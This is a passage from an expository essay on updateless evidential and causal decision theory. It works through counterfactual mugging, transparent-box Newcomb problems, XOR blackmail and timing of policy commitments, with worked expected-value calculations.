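The second formula also replaces the initial utilities iu with the current ones, u. In Meacham's example, an agent at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. Under the first formula, she must go on promoting happiness after she stops caring about it. Under the second, she still chooses from the standpoint of her earlier beliefs, but she pursues money. Neither result is obviously right, though the second formula has one advantage: like standard decision theory, it depends only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. When the agent's values never change, as in counterfactual mugging, the choice of utilities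 makes no difference.

Both formulas also leave out whether the agent will follow the strategy, which an earlier self might well know. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Under standard EDT, she should stay at home. Under his cohesive theories, she should go, because they evaluate each strategy on the supposition that she sticks to it, and the best strategy is to go and not drink. He accepts that this is counterintuitive. Assuming that the agent sticks to the strategy is harmless for a program that reliably executes its policy, but risky for people.

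Meacham also suggests extending the approach from one agent's acts at different times to the acts of different agents. A "global" strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. The theory ranks global strategies by an objective ur-prior, which avoids having to choose one agent's prior for all of them. Only those who accept that there is an objective ur-prior can adopt this version.

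### Ignorance of logical facts

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* also considers a "counterlogical mugging", in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose Omega pays if the digit is 1 and asks for money if it is 0, with the same amounts as before, and the digit is 0. An earlier self that hasn't calculated the digit gives each value a 50% probability and commits to paying, while one that has already done the calculation refuses.

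Before the toss, it was reasonable to be unsure how the coin would land, but the digit of π was never uncertain in that way, and removing the agent's evidence doesn't make it uncertain. On the usual theory, a probability function gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so even credences based on no evidence give probability 1 to the digit's actual value. An agent that uses ur-priors of this kind, or the credences of an ideal subject who knows all of mathematics, pays when it loses on a coin toss but refuses when it loses on a digit. To recommend paying in both cases, a theory must allow the earlier self to be ignorant of mathematics and specify how ignorant.

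The same difficulty arises outside bets on π, because what a program returns for a given input is also a mathematical fact. An earlier self that has worked out nothing about programs can't tell whether a particular piece of source code pays on tails, so it can't tell what Omega will find when it reads the code. An earlier self that has worked out everything knows what the agent's own program will do. If it is certain that the program refuses, then paying has probability zero, and E[U | pay] is undefined under the ordinary definition of conditional probability, which would require dividing by zero.

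The earlier self therefore has to know that Omega's forecast will match the program's output without knowing what the output is. This is possible in principle, just as someone can know that two calculators will agree on a sum without doing it themselves. The standard problems provide this knowledge by stipulating how accurate Omega is. An agent that had to establish Omega's accuracy for itself, as Dai's algorithm must when it examines Omega_Predict, would need to reason about code without working out its own answer. Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* lists how to set priors over logical facts, and whether to update on them, among the conceptual problems it doesn't address in detail.

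### Revising a poor prior

So far the prior has been reasonable. But a policy that is best according to the agent's prior can still turn out badly if that prior was poor, and an updateless agent doesn't correct its prior based on what it observes.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates this with a prior that gives a 50% chance of being born in "Lizard World" instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If their reward is larger than what the agent stands to gain from Omega, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth. Choosing a narrower prior isn't a good solution, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many worlds like Lizard World.

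The post also describes a mugging that Omega repeats every week, based on the same coin toss. Each week the agent pays $100, and if the coin had landed heads, it would have received $10,000 a week instead. The prior probability of heads is still 50%, so the hundredth payment looks as good as the first, and an updateless agent keeps paying forever.

One proposal in the post, "eventual learning", has the agent choose policies using a prior that lags behind its evidence. This prior consists of the beliefs the agent held at some earlier point, and that point keeps moving forward. With a lag of a year, the agent would stop catering to the lizards, and it would stop paying Omega after 52 weeks because its prior would then include the fact that the coin landed tails.

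The drawback is that the agent's plans again conflict over time. Viewed from before the toss, each week in which the agent doesn't pay loses it an expected $4,950, ignoring any discounting of later payments. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. The post replies that, to its author's knowledge, nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified either, and that an agent with a broad and foolish prior probably wouldn't.

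Another option is to keep the theory and allow only priors that limit how much one possible world can reward or punish what the agent does in another. This would keep the lizards' influence small. But if reality contains no such limit, this option requires the agent to believe something false.

The post also suggests treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain, so that none can demand unlimited sacrifices from the others. The agent might then pay Omega a few times but not forever. This approach has trouble with a single mugging, because the tails hypothesis only loses by paying and the heads hypothesis has nothing to offer in return. The post has to assume that the mugging is part of a larger bargain, and it calls its own analysis "hand-wavy".

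These proposals rest on an argument that agents don't fully know which prior they endorse. For example, designers might want an updateless AI to use humanity's prior when humans have narrowed that prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is theirs. If acting on one candidate would be disastrous according to the other, the designers would surely want the AI to find out which is correct instead of permanently compromising between them. The post argues that people considering updatelessness for themselves are in a similar position. This is a good reason to revise a prior that one no longer endorses, but it doesn't provide a way to distinguish such a revision from ordinary updating on the coin.

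A prior can also be poor because it omits a possibility. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Macé and colleagues ask what an agent should do when it thinks of something its earlier self had not considered. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or "dare" (drive on). One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her policy and then moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash.

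At first, Alice knows only of normal opponents, who swerve if they predict that she will dare whatever happens. She therefore commits to always daring, which she expects to be worth 0. Then she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her that some opponents may be crazy and dare no matter what she would do. Let c be the prior probability that she now thinks she should have given to a crazy opponent. Always daring is worth −10c, and a policy of swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10.

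A "closed-minded" updateless agent sticks to the original commitment and crashes if the opponent is crazy. An "open-minded" one revises its prior to include the new possibility and follows the best policy under that prior, but still doesn't condition on having seen the opponent dare. Macé and colleagues favour open-mindedness, but they show that others can exploit it. A normal opponent who foresees that Alice will revise her prior can dare in order to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1 from an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. They also consider an agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, that agent keeps daring and crashes into crazy opponents, like the closed-minded agent.

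The open-minded agent still needs a way to choose its new prior. Under a principle called reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. Someone who thought heads and tails equally likely, and then realises that the coin could land on its edge, should continue to think them equally likely. The principle doesn't fix the probability of the new possibility, so Alice can't use it to determine whether c is above 1/10. Macé and colleagues cite critics who deny that it holds in general, because becoming aware of something new may be evidence about the old possibilities too.

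Schipper (2025) proposes a more flexible rule, in which an agent has several priors and a degree of confidence in each. When the agent becomes aware of something new, it revises all of the priors and its confidence in them by reverse Bayesianism, then adopts the prior in which it now has the most confidence, which may not be the one it used before. An updateless agent that followed this rule could abandon a bad prior, but its commitments would be less stable. For example, if its prior for heads changed from 50% to 5%, it would no longer be willing to pay Omega, even though it had learned nothing about how the coin landed.

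## The evidential calculation

UEDT maximises E[U | policy]. To calculate this, we suppose that the agent has the policy, work out how likely each observation then is, and weight the resulting payoffs by those probabilities.

With transparent boxes, a policy of one-boxing on a full box is statistical evidence that an agent will find the box full. Suppose Omega meets 1,000 agents whose code would leave the $1,000 beside a full box and 1,000 whose code would take it. About 990 agents in the first group find the box full, compared with about 10 in the second, so someone who knows only an agent's group can guess fairly well what it will find.

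UEDT can use these frequencies without explaining them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a model of correlations alone is easier to obtain than one that predicts the effects of interventions. In principle, one could read the code of many similar agents and note each one's policy and winnings.

### Four policies at 99% accuracy

The table multiplies each payoff by the probability of the observation that leads to it.

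| Policy | Box full | Box empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box only if full | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box only if empty | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

UEDT therefore recommends taking only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Almost all of the expected value comes from the response to a full box. If an agent one-boxes when the box is full, the box is rarely empty, so taking the $1,000 when it is empty adds only $10 to the expected value.

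The agent can choose its responses to a full second box and an empty one separately, and formulas from Yudkowsky and Soares show that its response to an empty box has little effect on which response to a full box is better. Let q be the agent's probability that it would take both boxes on finding the second one empty. The expected value of one-boxing on a full box is $990,000 + $10q, and that of two-boxing on it is $10,010 + $990q. One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 whatever q is.

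The originals contain two slips in these figures, but neither changes which policy comes out best. Yudkowsky and Soares print "$110,00" where the second formula needs $10,010. MacDermott and colleagues give the correct total of $11,000 for agents that always two-box, but the sum in their footnote comes to $10,990 because it uses $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 as the payoff for taking both boxes when the second is full.

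### How accurate Omega must be

Let a be Omega's accuracy, the same for every policy. We can compare the best policy that one-boxes on a full box with the best one that two-boxes on it:

One-box only if full: a × $1,000,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000

Always two-box: (1 − a) × $1,001,000 + a × $1,000

The first is larger when 1,999,000a > 1,000,000, so a must be above about 50.03%. The threshold was 50.05% with an opaque box, where a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 every time. It is slightly lower here because the agent gives up the $1,000 only when it sees the million, which happens about half the time when a is near the threshold.

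UEDT can recommend one-boxing even when Omega is badly wrong about one kind of agent. Suppose Omega fills the box for a fraction f of the agents that would one-box on seeing it full and a fraction g of those that would two-box. One-boxing on a full box is the better policy whenever f − g is greater than f/1,000, so with these prizes the policy only needs to be weak evidence of a full box. If Omega fills the box for 99% of the one-boxers and 98% of the two-boxers, it is wrong about nearly every two-boxer, but UEDT still recommends leaving the thousand.

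*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation of a predictor that reads policies. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several probability models without assigning probabilities to them. The agent ranks policies by their expected value under the least favourable model.

The simulation used Newcomb's original problem with an opaque box and smaller prizes, $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A policy was a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor read p and predicted one-boxing with probability

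p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

where α is its accuracy, from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for a perfect predictor. The opaque box contributes $10 times this probability, and the transparent box contributes $1 times 1 − p. Moving from p = 0 to p = 1 therefore changes the expected reward by 20α − 11 dollars, which is positive when α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50.

In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above this threshold, two-boxed below it and earned the best available reward. Randomising gave no advantage because the expected reward is linear in p. The "perfect" predictor matches only the agent's rate of one-boxing, so with p = 0.5 it would be right about individual choices only half the time.

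The experiment checks that the program does this arithmetic correctly. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Because it had only one model to consider, ranking policies by the worst case was the same as ranking them by expected value. They say their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, while EDT one-boxes without representing the causal structure properly. The rewards are not evidence for that distinction, because an agent following EDT would have one-boxed above the same threshold and earned the same money.

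The result is more interesting given a finding they cite from James Bell and co-authors, who studied agents that learn the value of each act from the rewards they receive. In problems with predictors, such agents can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, meaning policies that still look best to an agent that expects to follow them. Other policies may earn more.

### A letter about termites

With transparent boxes, UEDT does better than EDT because it keeps evidence that EDT loses once the agent has looked. In some other problems, the observation itself creates a misleading correlation, and UEDT does better by not conditioning on the observation. UEDT's advantage therefore doesn't always come from having more correlations to exploit.

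Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

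The problem is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". In LessWrong's *termite dilemma* entry, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor did not put the termites there and makes no threat.

Suppose the homeowner follows EDT and has just opened the letter. If she pays, the house must be free of termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, the house must have them, and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is far better news, so she pays.

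To compare policies, we need the chance of termites before any letter arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares leave it unknown, but we will assume it is 1% and that the predictor makes no mistakes.

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, $1,000,000 of damage | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, $1,000,000 of damage | No letter, no cost | $10,000 |

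Under UEDT, she should refuse. The chance of termites doesn't affect the ranking of the two policies, because a policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 whenever the house is sound and saves nothing when it isn't. Her policy affects how often she receives the letter and what the letter means, but the policy is not evidence about whether the house has termites.

EDT pays because of a correlation that appears only once the letter arrives. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin. The results are independent, but once an honest observer announces that exactly one coin landed heads, either result reveals the other, though neither coin affected the other. The letter correlates the termites with the homeowner's willingness to pay in the same way. By contrast, seeing the million in a transparent box removes a correlation between the policy and the contents. UEDT uses the correlations that held before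 the observation, so in both problems it judges each policy by how agents who follow it fare.

Soares and Fallenstein presented an earlier version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where the difference is much larger. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system sends a similar message and asks for $100 million. After receiving it, a system that follows EDT pays, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. Before the message arrives, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for refusing. Under the paying policy, the system would nearly always pay $100 million for reassurance about an event that was already very unlikely.

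Ellery Eells argued that in other problems, followers of EDT can often avoid this kind of result by knowing themselves better. On his view, known as the tickle defence, an agent that is aware of its own inclinations already has the evidence that its act would provide. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this doesn't help with the letter, because even a homeowner who knows she will pay will think that refusing would mean she has termites. To avoid paying, she would have to assign it zero probability, and then EDT could not evaluate paying at all.

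EDT also does badly when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the predictor forecasts her response with 99% accuracy and the chance of termites is still 1%. If she gets the letter and refuses to pay, termites and a mistaken forecast are equally likely explanations for the letter, so the chance of damage is 50%. If she pays, the chance is only about 0.01%. EDT therefore still recommends paying, even though a policy of paying costs about $980 more on average than a policy of refusing.

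### A bet with an announcement

Termites and scandals are rare, but the same mistake can cost an agent money nearly every time it acts. In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, Frank Arntzenius (2007) describes Mary, who repeatedly bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She must choose one of two bets each time, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of the games.

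| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Just before Mary chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games' outcomes tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, the Yankees bet would pay $1 and the Red Sox bet $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees bet would cost her $2 and the Red Sox bet $1. Mary follows EDT, so she prefers the Red Sox bet either way.

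Over ten games, Mary expects to lose $7. If she had decided beforehand to always bet on the Yankees, she would have expected to gain $7. Like the letter, the announcement depends both on her choice and on something she can't influence, so it creates a correlation between them. Before hearing it, she can see that her choice of team is no evidence of who will win.

We have compared only two of her four policies. The other two make her bet depend on what she hears, and under each of them the predictor sometimes can't say anything true. Suppose she would bet on the Yankees if told that she will win and on the Red Sox if told that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win, "you will win" makes her bet on the Yankees and lose, and "you will lose" makes her bet on the Red Sox and win. The reverse policy causes the same problem when the Yankees are going to win. This problem also arose with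 transparent boxes when Omega had to predict the act itself. Arntzenius's story therefore lets UEDT compare always betting on one team with always betting on the other, but it would need a further rule before UEDT could rank all four policies.

Arntzenius uses the bet to defend CDT against the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. A follower of CDT who treats a Yankees win and a Red Sox win as the possible states of the world ignores the announcement and bets on the Yankees every time. He predictably ends up richer than Mary, so the argument can count against EDT as well.

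Arntzenius also doesn't think that greater wealth always shows better reasoning. His other example is the transparent boxes, where he calls it insane to leave the smaller prize when one can see the larger one is there, even though people who leave it end up richer. UEDT gives the profitable answer in both examples. Someone who shares his view will accept its arithmetic in both but agree with its advice only about the baseball.

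### Policies chosen after the observation

As in counterfactual mugging, comparing policies doesn't help an agent that still conditions on what it has seen, ranking them by E[U | policy, observation]. When it sees a full box, the two policies on which it takes only that box are each worth $1,000,000, and the two on which it takes both boxes are each worth $1,001,000, so it takes both. It also pays after receiving the termite letter.

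Seeing a full box is strong evidence about the agent's own policy, but that evidence plays no part in the comparison between one-boxing and two-boxing. Suppose the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to have a policy of one-boxing or two-boxing when the box is full. On seeing a full box, it should become 99% sure that it is a one-boxer. But to evaluate two-boxing, it supposes that it has the two-boxing policy and that the box is full, however rarely the two occur together. That rarity affects the policy's value only if the agent still counts the cases in which the box is empty.

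MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy differs from choosing an act when both choices condition on the observation. They suggest we could regard all these theories as ranking policies, with some theories conditioning on the current observation and others not.

The name "policy-evidential decision theory" is therefore misleading if it suggests UEDT. Everitt and colleagues define that theory for agents that act and observe repeatedly over a fixed lifetime. They first describe an action-evidential agent, which predicts its next observation from everything that has happened so far and the act it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also uses the acts it would take in later situations, up to the end of its lifetime. It uses the probability

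P(next observation | history so far, policy from now on)

A problem about a parasite that makes people fond of cats illustrates the difference between policy-evidential and action-evidential agents. An agent may meet a kitten later, and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent takes its policy of refusing to pet any kitten it meets as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets no such evidence before it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

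Unlike UEDT, both agents condition on past observations. In another example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Everitt and colleagues find that both evidential agents avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. With our prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, such an agent expects $990,000 if it doesn't look and $11,000 if it does, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. A UEDT agent has no reason to avoid the information. If Omega predicts only the response to a full box, looking is worth $10 to the agent, because it can take the $1,000 when it sees that the opaque box is empty.

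Arntzenius objects to EDT on similar grounds. In a Newcomb problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and a 90% reliable predictor, EDT values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. But the agent knows in advance that, whatever it sees in the box, it will then value two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing. Arntzenius holds that new evidence alone shouldn't produce such a foreseeable change in what a rational person wants. UEDT avoids the change, but only because it doesn't revise its ranking when evidence arrives. Arntzenius, however, has in mind agents who learn from evidence and whose later judgements therefore deserve trust.

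### What counts as having a policy

Even at the start of its life, when it has no past to condition on, a policy-evidential agent does a different calculation from UEDT. Everitt and colleagues define the evidence that a policy provides by the set of histories in which the agent's acts fit the policy, and an agent's acts can fit a policy even if its source code doesn't implement it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent adopts the policy of doing something very strange if it rains. Before adopting the policy, the agent thought it would act this way on only 1% of rainy days. As long as the agent does what it was going to do anyway on dry days, every dry day fits the policy, but only 1% of rainy days do. Given that the agent's acts fit the policy, the chance of rain falls from 50% to about 1%. The agent therefore seems to have made rain less likely by adopting the policy.

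Everitt and colleagues raise this worry. They answer that their theory would usually rule out such a policy, because the agent must choose what looks best at each point, and the strange act usually wouldn't look best once it was raining. This answer doesn't work for UEDT, which sometimes recommends acts that no longer look best after the observation. UEDT has to treat the policy as a property of the agent's code, as in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs. Whether the code prescribes a strange act in the rain is independent of the weather, so the chance of rain stays at 50% under every policy.

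A problem from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates the same distinction between code and conduct. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it must then pay $1,000 for a check-up. If an agent following EDT believes that it almost always takes $1, it treats taking $100 as evidence that a ray has struck, which would mean a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, and its belief about itself proves correct. UEDT instead evaluates the policy of taking $100 by how well agents with that policy in their code do. A ray is no more likely to strike them than anyone else, so they nearly always leave with $100. This works only because the ray changes the act but not the code. If rays rewrote the code, and agents almost never came to have a policy of taking $100 in any other way, having that policy would be evidence of a ray, and UEDT would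 also recommend taking the $1.

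## The causal calculation and when the code is read

UCDT chooses the policy with the highest E[U | do(policy)]. To calculate this, we imagine installing a policy in the agent from outside and work out what follows.

With transparent boxes, arrows run from the policy to the prediction and to the act, and no arrow runs into the policy. Ordinary CDT intervenes on the act. This cuts the arrow from policy to act, so the act loses its connection with the prediction. UCDT intervenes one step earlier. An intervention removes only the arrows that run into a node, and here there are none to remove, so

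P(prediction, act | do(policy)) = P(prediction, act | policy)

The four expected values are therefore the same as for UEDT, so UCDT also recommends one-boxing on a full box and two-boxing on an empty one. UCDT recommends this policy because installing it causes Omega to fill the box, whereas UEDT recommends it because having it is evidence that the box is full.

In principle, one could estimate the causal values by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest assigning policies to agents at random and recording what happens to the agents. The experimenter would have to decide whether to assign the policies before or after Omega reads the agents' code, and the two experiments would give very different results.

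### Where on the timeline the policy changes

The transparent-box problem has four steps:

1. Someone writes the agent's code.
2. Omega reads the code.
3. Omega fills the second box or leaves it empty.
4. The agent runs, which means that it looks at the boxes and then acts.

If the earlier self installs a policy before step 2, Omega reads the new code and the expected values are those above. If it does so later, Omega has already read the old code. The box is then full with some probability p that no longer depends on which policy the earlier self installs:

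One-box only if full: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Always two-box: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Always two-boxing is now better by p × $1,000. It also beats the other two policies, since both leave $1,000 behind when the box is empty. With an opaque box, two-boxing is better by the full $1,000, whatever p is.

To affect what Omega puts in the box, a commitment must be made before Omega reads the code, no matter when Omega fills the box. If Omega reads the code on Monday and fills the box on Friday, a commitment made on Wednesday comes too late, even though the box is still empty.

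UEDT is less sensitive to timing. Suppose an agent commits to one-boxing after Omega has read its code. That code included whatever led the agent to commit, so an Omega that can run the code will probably have foreseen the commitment. The commitment is therefore still good evidence that the box is full, even though it doesn't cause the box to be full.

| When the earlier self installs the policy | UCDT, on a full box | UEDT, on a full box |
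|---|---|---|
| Before Omega reads the code | One-box | One-box |
| After the reading, before Omega fills the box | Two-box | One-box |
| After Omega fills the box, before the agent looks | Two-box | One-box |

For some predictors, the agent's whole life falls into the lower rows. The predictor in Meacham's example makes her prediction before the agent is born. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Committing to one-box after birth has no effect on the prediction, so the causal version recommends two-boxing from every later standpoint.

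They add that one could in principle imagine, from a standpoint before birth, the agent intervening on its own genes. One-boxing is then the better policy, because genes that lead to one-boxing also lead to the prediction of one-boxing. The causal calculation can therefore support either act, depending on how far back we place the intervention. Cooper and colleagues avoid the issue by defining the best policy evidentially. They note that this amounts to using the causal definition from a standpoint so early that all the dependence is causal.

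This standpoint may be hard to take seriously. No agent has ever chosen its own genes, and one that did would also be choosing everything else the genes cause, whereas installing a policy changes only the policy and its effects.

### Two jobs for the earlier self

The earlier self supplies both a prior, which determines how likely the various possibilities are, and a point of intervention, which determines what a change of policy can affect. In stories about contracts signed at noon, both belong to the same moment, but when the earlier self is imaginary, they can belong to different moments.

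Using an earlier prior does not let the agent causally affect earlier events. Meacham's cohesive decision theory can use ur-priors, which are the earliest possible priors because they rest on no evidence. Even so, if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, giving the agent a different strategy from birth onwards would not change the prediction. Ur-priors make the agent uncertain about the prediction but give the agent no influence over it.

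The same thing can happen in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the earlier self doesn't know how the coin landed, but Omega has already read the code. Let g be the probability that the reading showed an agent that pays:

Pay: 0.5 × g × $10 − 0.5 × $1

Refuse: 0.5 × g × $10

Refusing is better by $0.50. The prior is the same one that made paying worth $4.50, but changing the policy can no longer cause the prize. An advocate of UCDT who wants the agent to pay must therefore exclude the result of the toss from what the earlier self knows and also place the intervention before the code is read.

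### When the agent doesn't know whether it is too late

An agent may not know when someone read its code, or whether anyone has read it yet. Suppose a CDT agent can commit to one-boxing in the original problem with an opaque box. Omega is 99% accurate, and the agent assigns probability r to Omega not having read its code yet.

If the reading is still to come, committing raises the expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, a gain of $979,000. If the reading is over, committing costs $1,000. The agent should commit when

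979,000r > 1,000(1 − r)

which means that r must be greater than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. A follower of CDT should therefore refuse to commit only if it is about 99.9% sure that it is too late. With a 51% accurate predictor, the gain from an early commitment is much smaller, and the threshold rises to 5%.

Transparent boxes make committing even more attractive, because the agent gives up the $1,000 only if it sees that the box is full. Suppose the agent thinks that if Omega has already read its code, that code was a two-boxer's. In that case the box has only a 1% chance of being full, so committing too late has an expected cost of $10. Committing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that Omega has yet to read the code is more than about 1 in 98,000.

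### What a follower of CDT would turn itself into

Suppose an agent that follows CDT gains the ability to rewrite its own code at noon on Monday. It knows it will face two Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor read its code on Sunday, and the other will read it on Tuesday.

Rewriting itself on Monday can't affect the first prediction, so the agent makes its new code two-box in that problem, which gains the agent $1,000. The second prediction will depend on the new code, so the agent makes the code one-box there, which gains the agent $979,000. On Friday, the two pairs of boxes may look alike, but the new code will treat them differently because the predictors read the agent's code at different times.

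CDT thus recommends that the agent stop following CDT, but it doesn't recommend switching to UEDT. The new program acts like a follower of UCDT whose point of intervention is always noon on Monday and whose prior is what the agent believed at that time. If Omega later describes a coin toss and asks for $1, the program pays only if Omega read the code after noon on Monday and the agent didn't yet know at noon that the coin had landed tails.

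Meacham, using a term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, calls a decision rule "self-recommending" from a given standpoint if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest. CDT is not self-recommending on Monday, because it ranks the new program above one that would go on following CDT until Friday.

Every predictor who reads the old code will expect two-boxing, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself as early as it can. It also has a reason to make the new program one-box in doubtful cases, because even a small chance that the predictor read the code after the rewrite is enough to favor one-boxing.

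This differs from UCDT as Casper uses it. Casper's rule always places the imagined commitment before Omega reads the code, so it recommends one-boxing in both of Friday's problems. A follower of CDT would never rewrite itself to one-box in both, because doing so in the first would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing. The argument that CDT agents would make themselves one-box therefore supports UCDT only when Omega reads the code after the agent has had a chance to change it.

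### When the earlier self knows that the box is full

We have not yet combined an early intervention with a prior that includes the observation. An agent that sees the million might ask how it would have fared if it had had a different policy before Omega read its code. The answer depends on whether the agent intervenes on its policy before or after it conditions on seeing the million. The derivation below applies the standard rules for causal models. Only its starting point comes from MacDermott and colleagues: an agent that chooses a policy while conditioning on its observation does not behave updatelessly.

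If we intervene first, we calculate E[U | do(policy), box full]. We install a policy, consider everything that might then happen, and discard the cases in which the box is empty. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it does for an evidential agent that conditions on the full box.

An agent that conditions first learns about its actual situation from the full box, then holds those facts fixed and asks what another policy would have caused. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, by Arvid Sjölander, calculates counterfactuals for individual agents in this way. Each agent has its own values for all the background factors that the model leaves unexplained, and these values stay the same when the agent's act is changed.

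In the transparent-box problem, the background factor that matters is whether Omega makes a mistake. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability 0.99 and otherwise predicts the opposite, and that the agent's policy has no effect on which of these happens. Suppose also that, before looking, the agent thought it equally likely that its code would one-box or two-box on a full box. The calculation has three steps:

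1. The box is full, so Omega either correctly predicted one-boxing or wrongly predicted it. The first is 99 times as likely, so the agent is 99% sure that Omega made no mistake.
2. The agent imagines a different policy in its code and keeps the 99%.
3. It works out what Omega would then have done. One-boxing only on a full box is worth $990,010, and always two-boxing is worth $11,000.

This order favours one-boxing, because if the agent had been a two-boxer, the box would probably have been empty. An agent can therefore see the million, accept all the evidence and still conclude from a causal calculation that it should leave the thousand.

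The result does not hold if the agent was more than about 99% sure that it was a two-boxer, as a committed follower of CDT is likely to be. A full box is then better evidence of a mistake by Omega than of a one-boxing policy, so the calculation favours two-boxing.

The figures also depend on how Omega makes mistakes. Suppose that 98% of the time Omega reads the code correctly, and the other 2% of the time it ignores the code and fills the box with probability 0.5. One-boxers still find the box full 99% of the time and two-boxers 1% of the time. If the agent again starts with even odds on its own policy, it values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $21,000. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 are enough to calculate E[U | do(policy)], but they don't determine what would have happened to this particular agent under a different policy.

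In counterfactual mugging, an agent that conditions on the coin having landed tails refuses to pay, whether it conditions before or after intervening on its policy. Changing the policy doesn't change how the coin landed. For the agent to pay, the calculation has to leave out the observation and use an updateless prior, as in UCDT.

### Intervening on the theory itself

Sjölander also uses interventions to compare whole decision theories. He complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that agents in a population would get if someone made them follow d. He has in mind a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, for instance through education or regulation.

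Let x be the small sum in Newcomb's problem and z the large one. The measure is then

E(U(d)) = x · P(agents two-box under d) + z · P(predictor expects one-boxing under d)

In his model, followers of CDT two-box, while followers of EDT one-box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which replacing EDT with CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT does better than EDT if Δ is less than x/z, and worse if Δ is greater. With the usual prizes, x/z is 1/1,000.

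The size of Δ depends on what the predictor has access to. If she uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a different theory leaves her predictions unchanged, so Δ is zero and CDT comes out $1,000 ahead. Sjölander suggests she might also pick up things that a person's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. If she is 99% accurate about whichever theory people have been taught, Δ is 0.98 and EDT comes out $979,000 ahead. Sjölander thinks the usual statement of the problem allows the theory to affect the prediction.

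The measure agrees with the calculation for an agent that is unsure whether the predictor has finished reading. If the policy-maker assigns probability r to the predictor not having examined people yet, Δ is 0.98r. Δ exceeds one in a thousand when r is above about 0.1%, which was the threshold for committing.

In more ordinary problems, Sjölander's results favour causal reasoning. He assumes that a theory affects an agent's utility only through the act it leads to, and that agents have correct models of the quantities they maximise under their theory. CDT then does at least as well as EDT. His new "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises its own counterfactual utility instead of a population average, does at least as well as any other theory. Newcomb's problem violates the first assumption, because the theory also affects the payoff through the prediction. Agents following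 personal decision theory two-box there and do no better than those following CDT.

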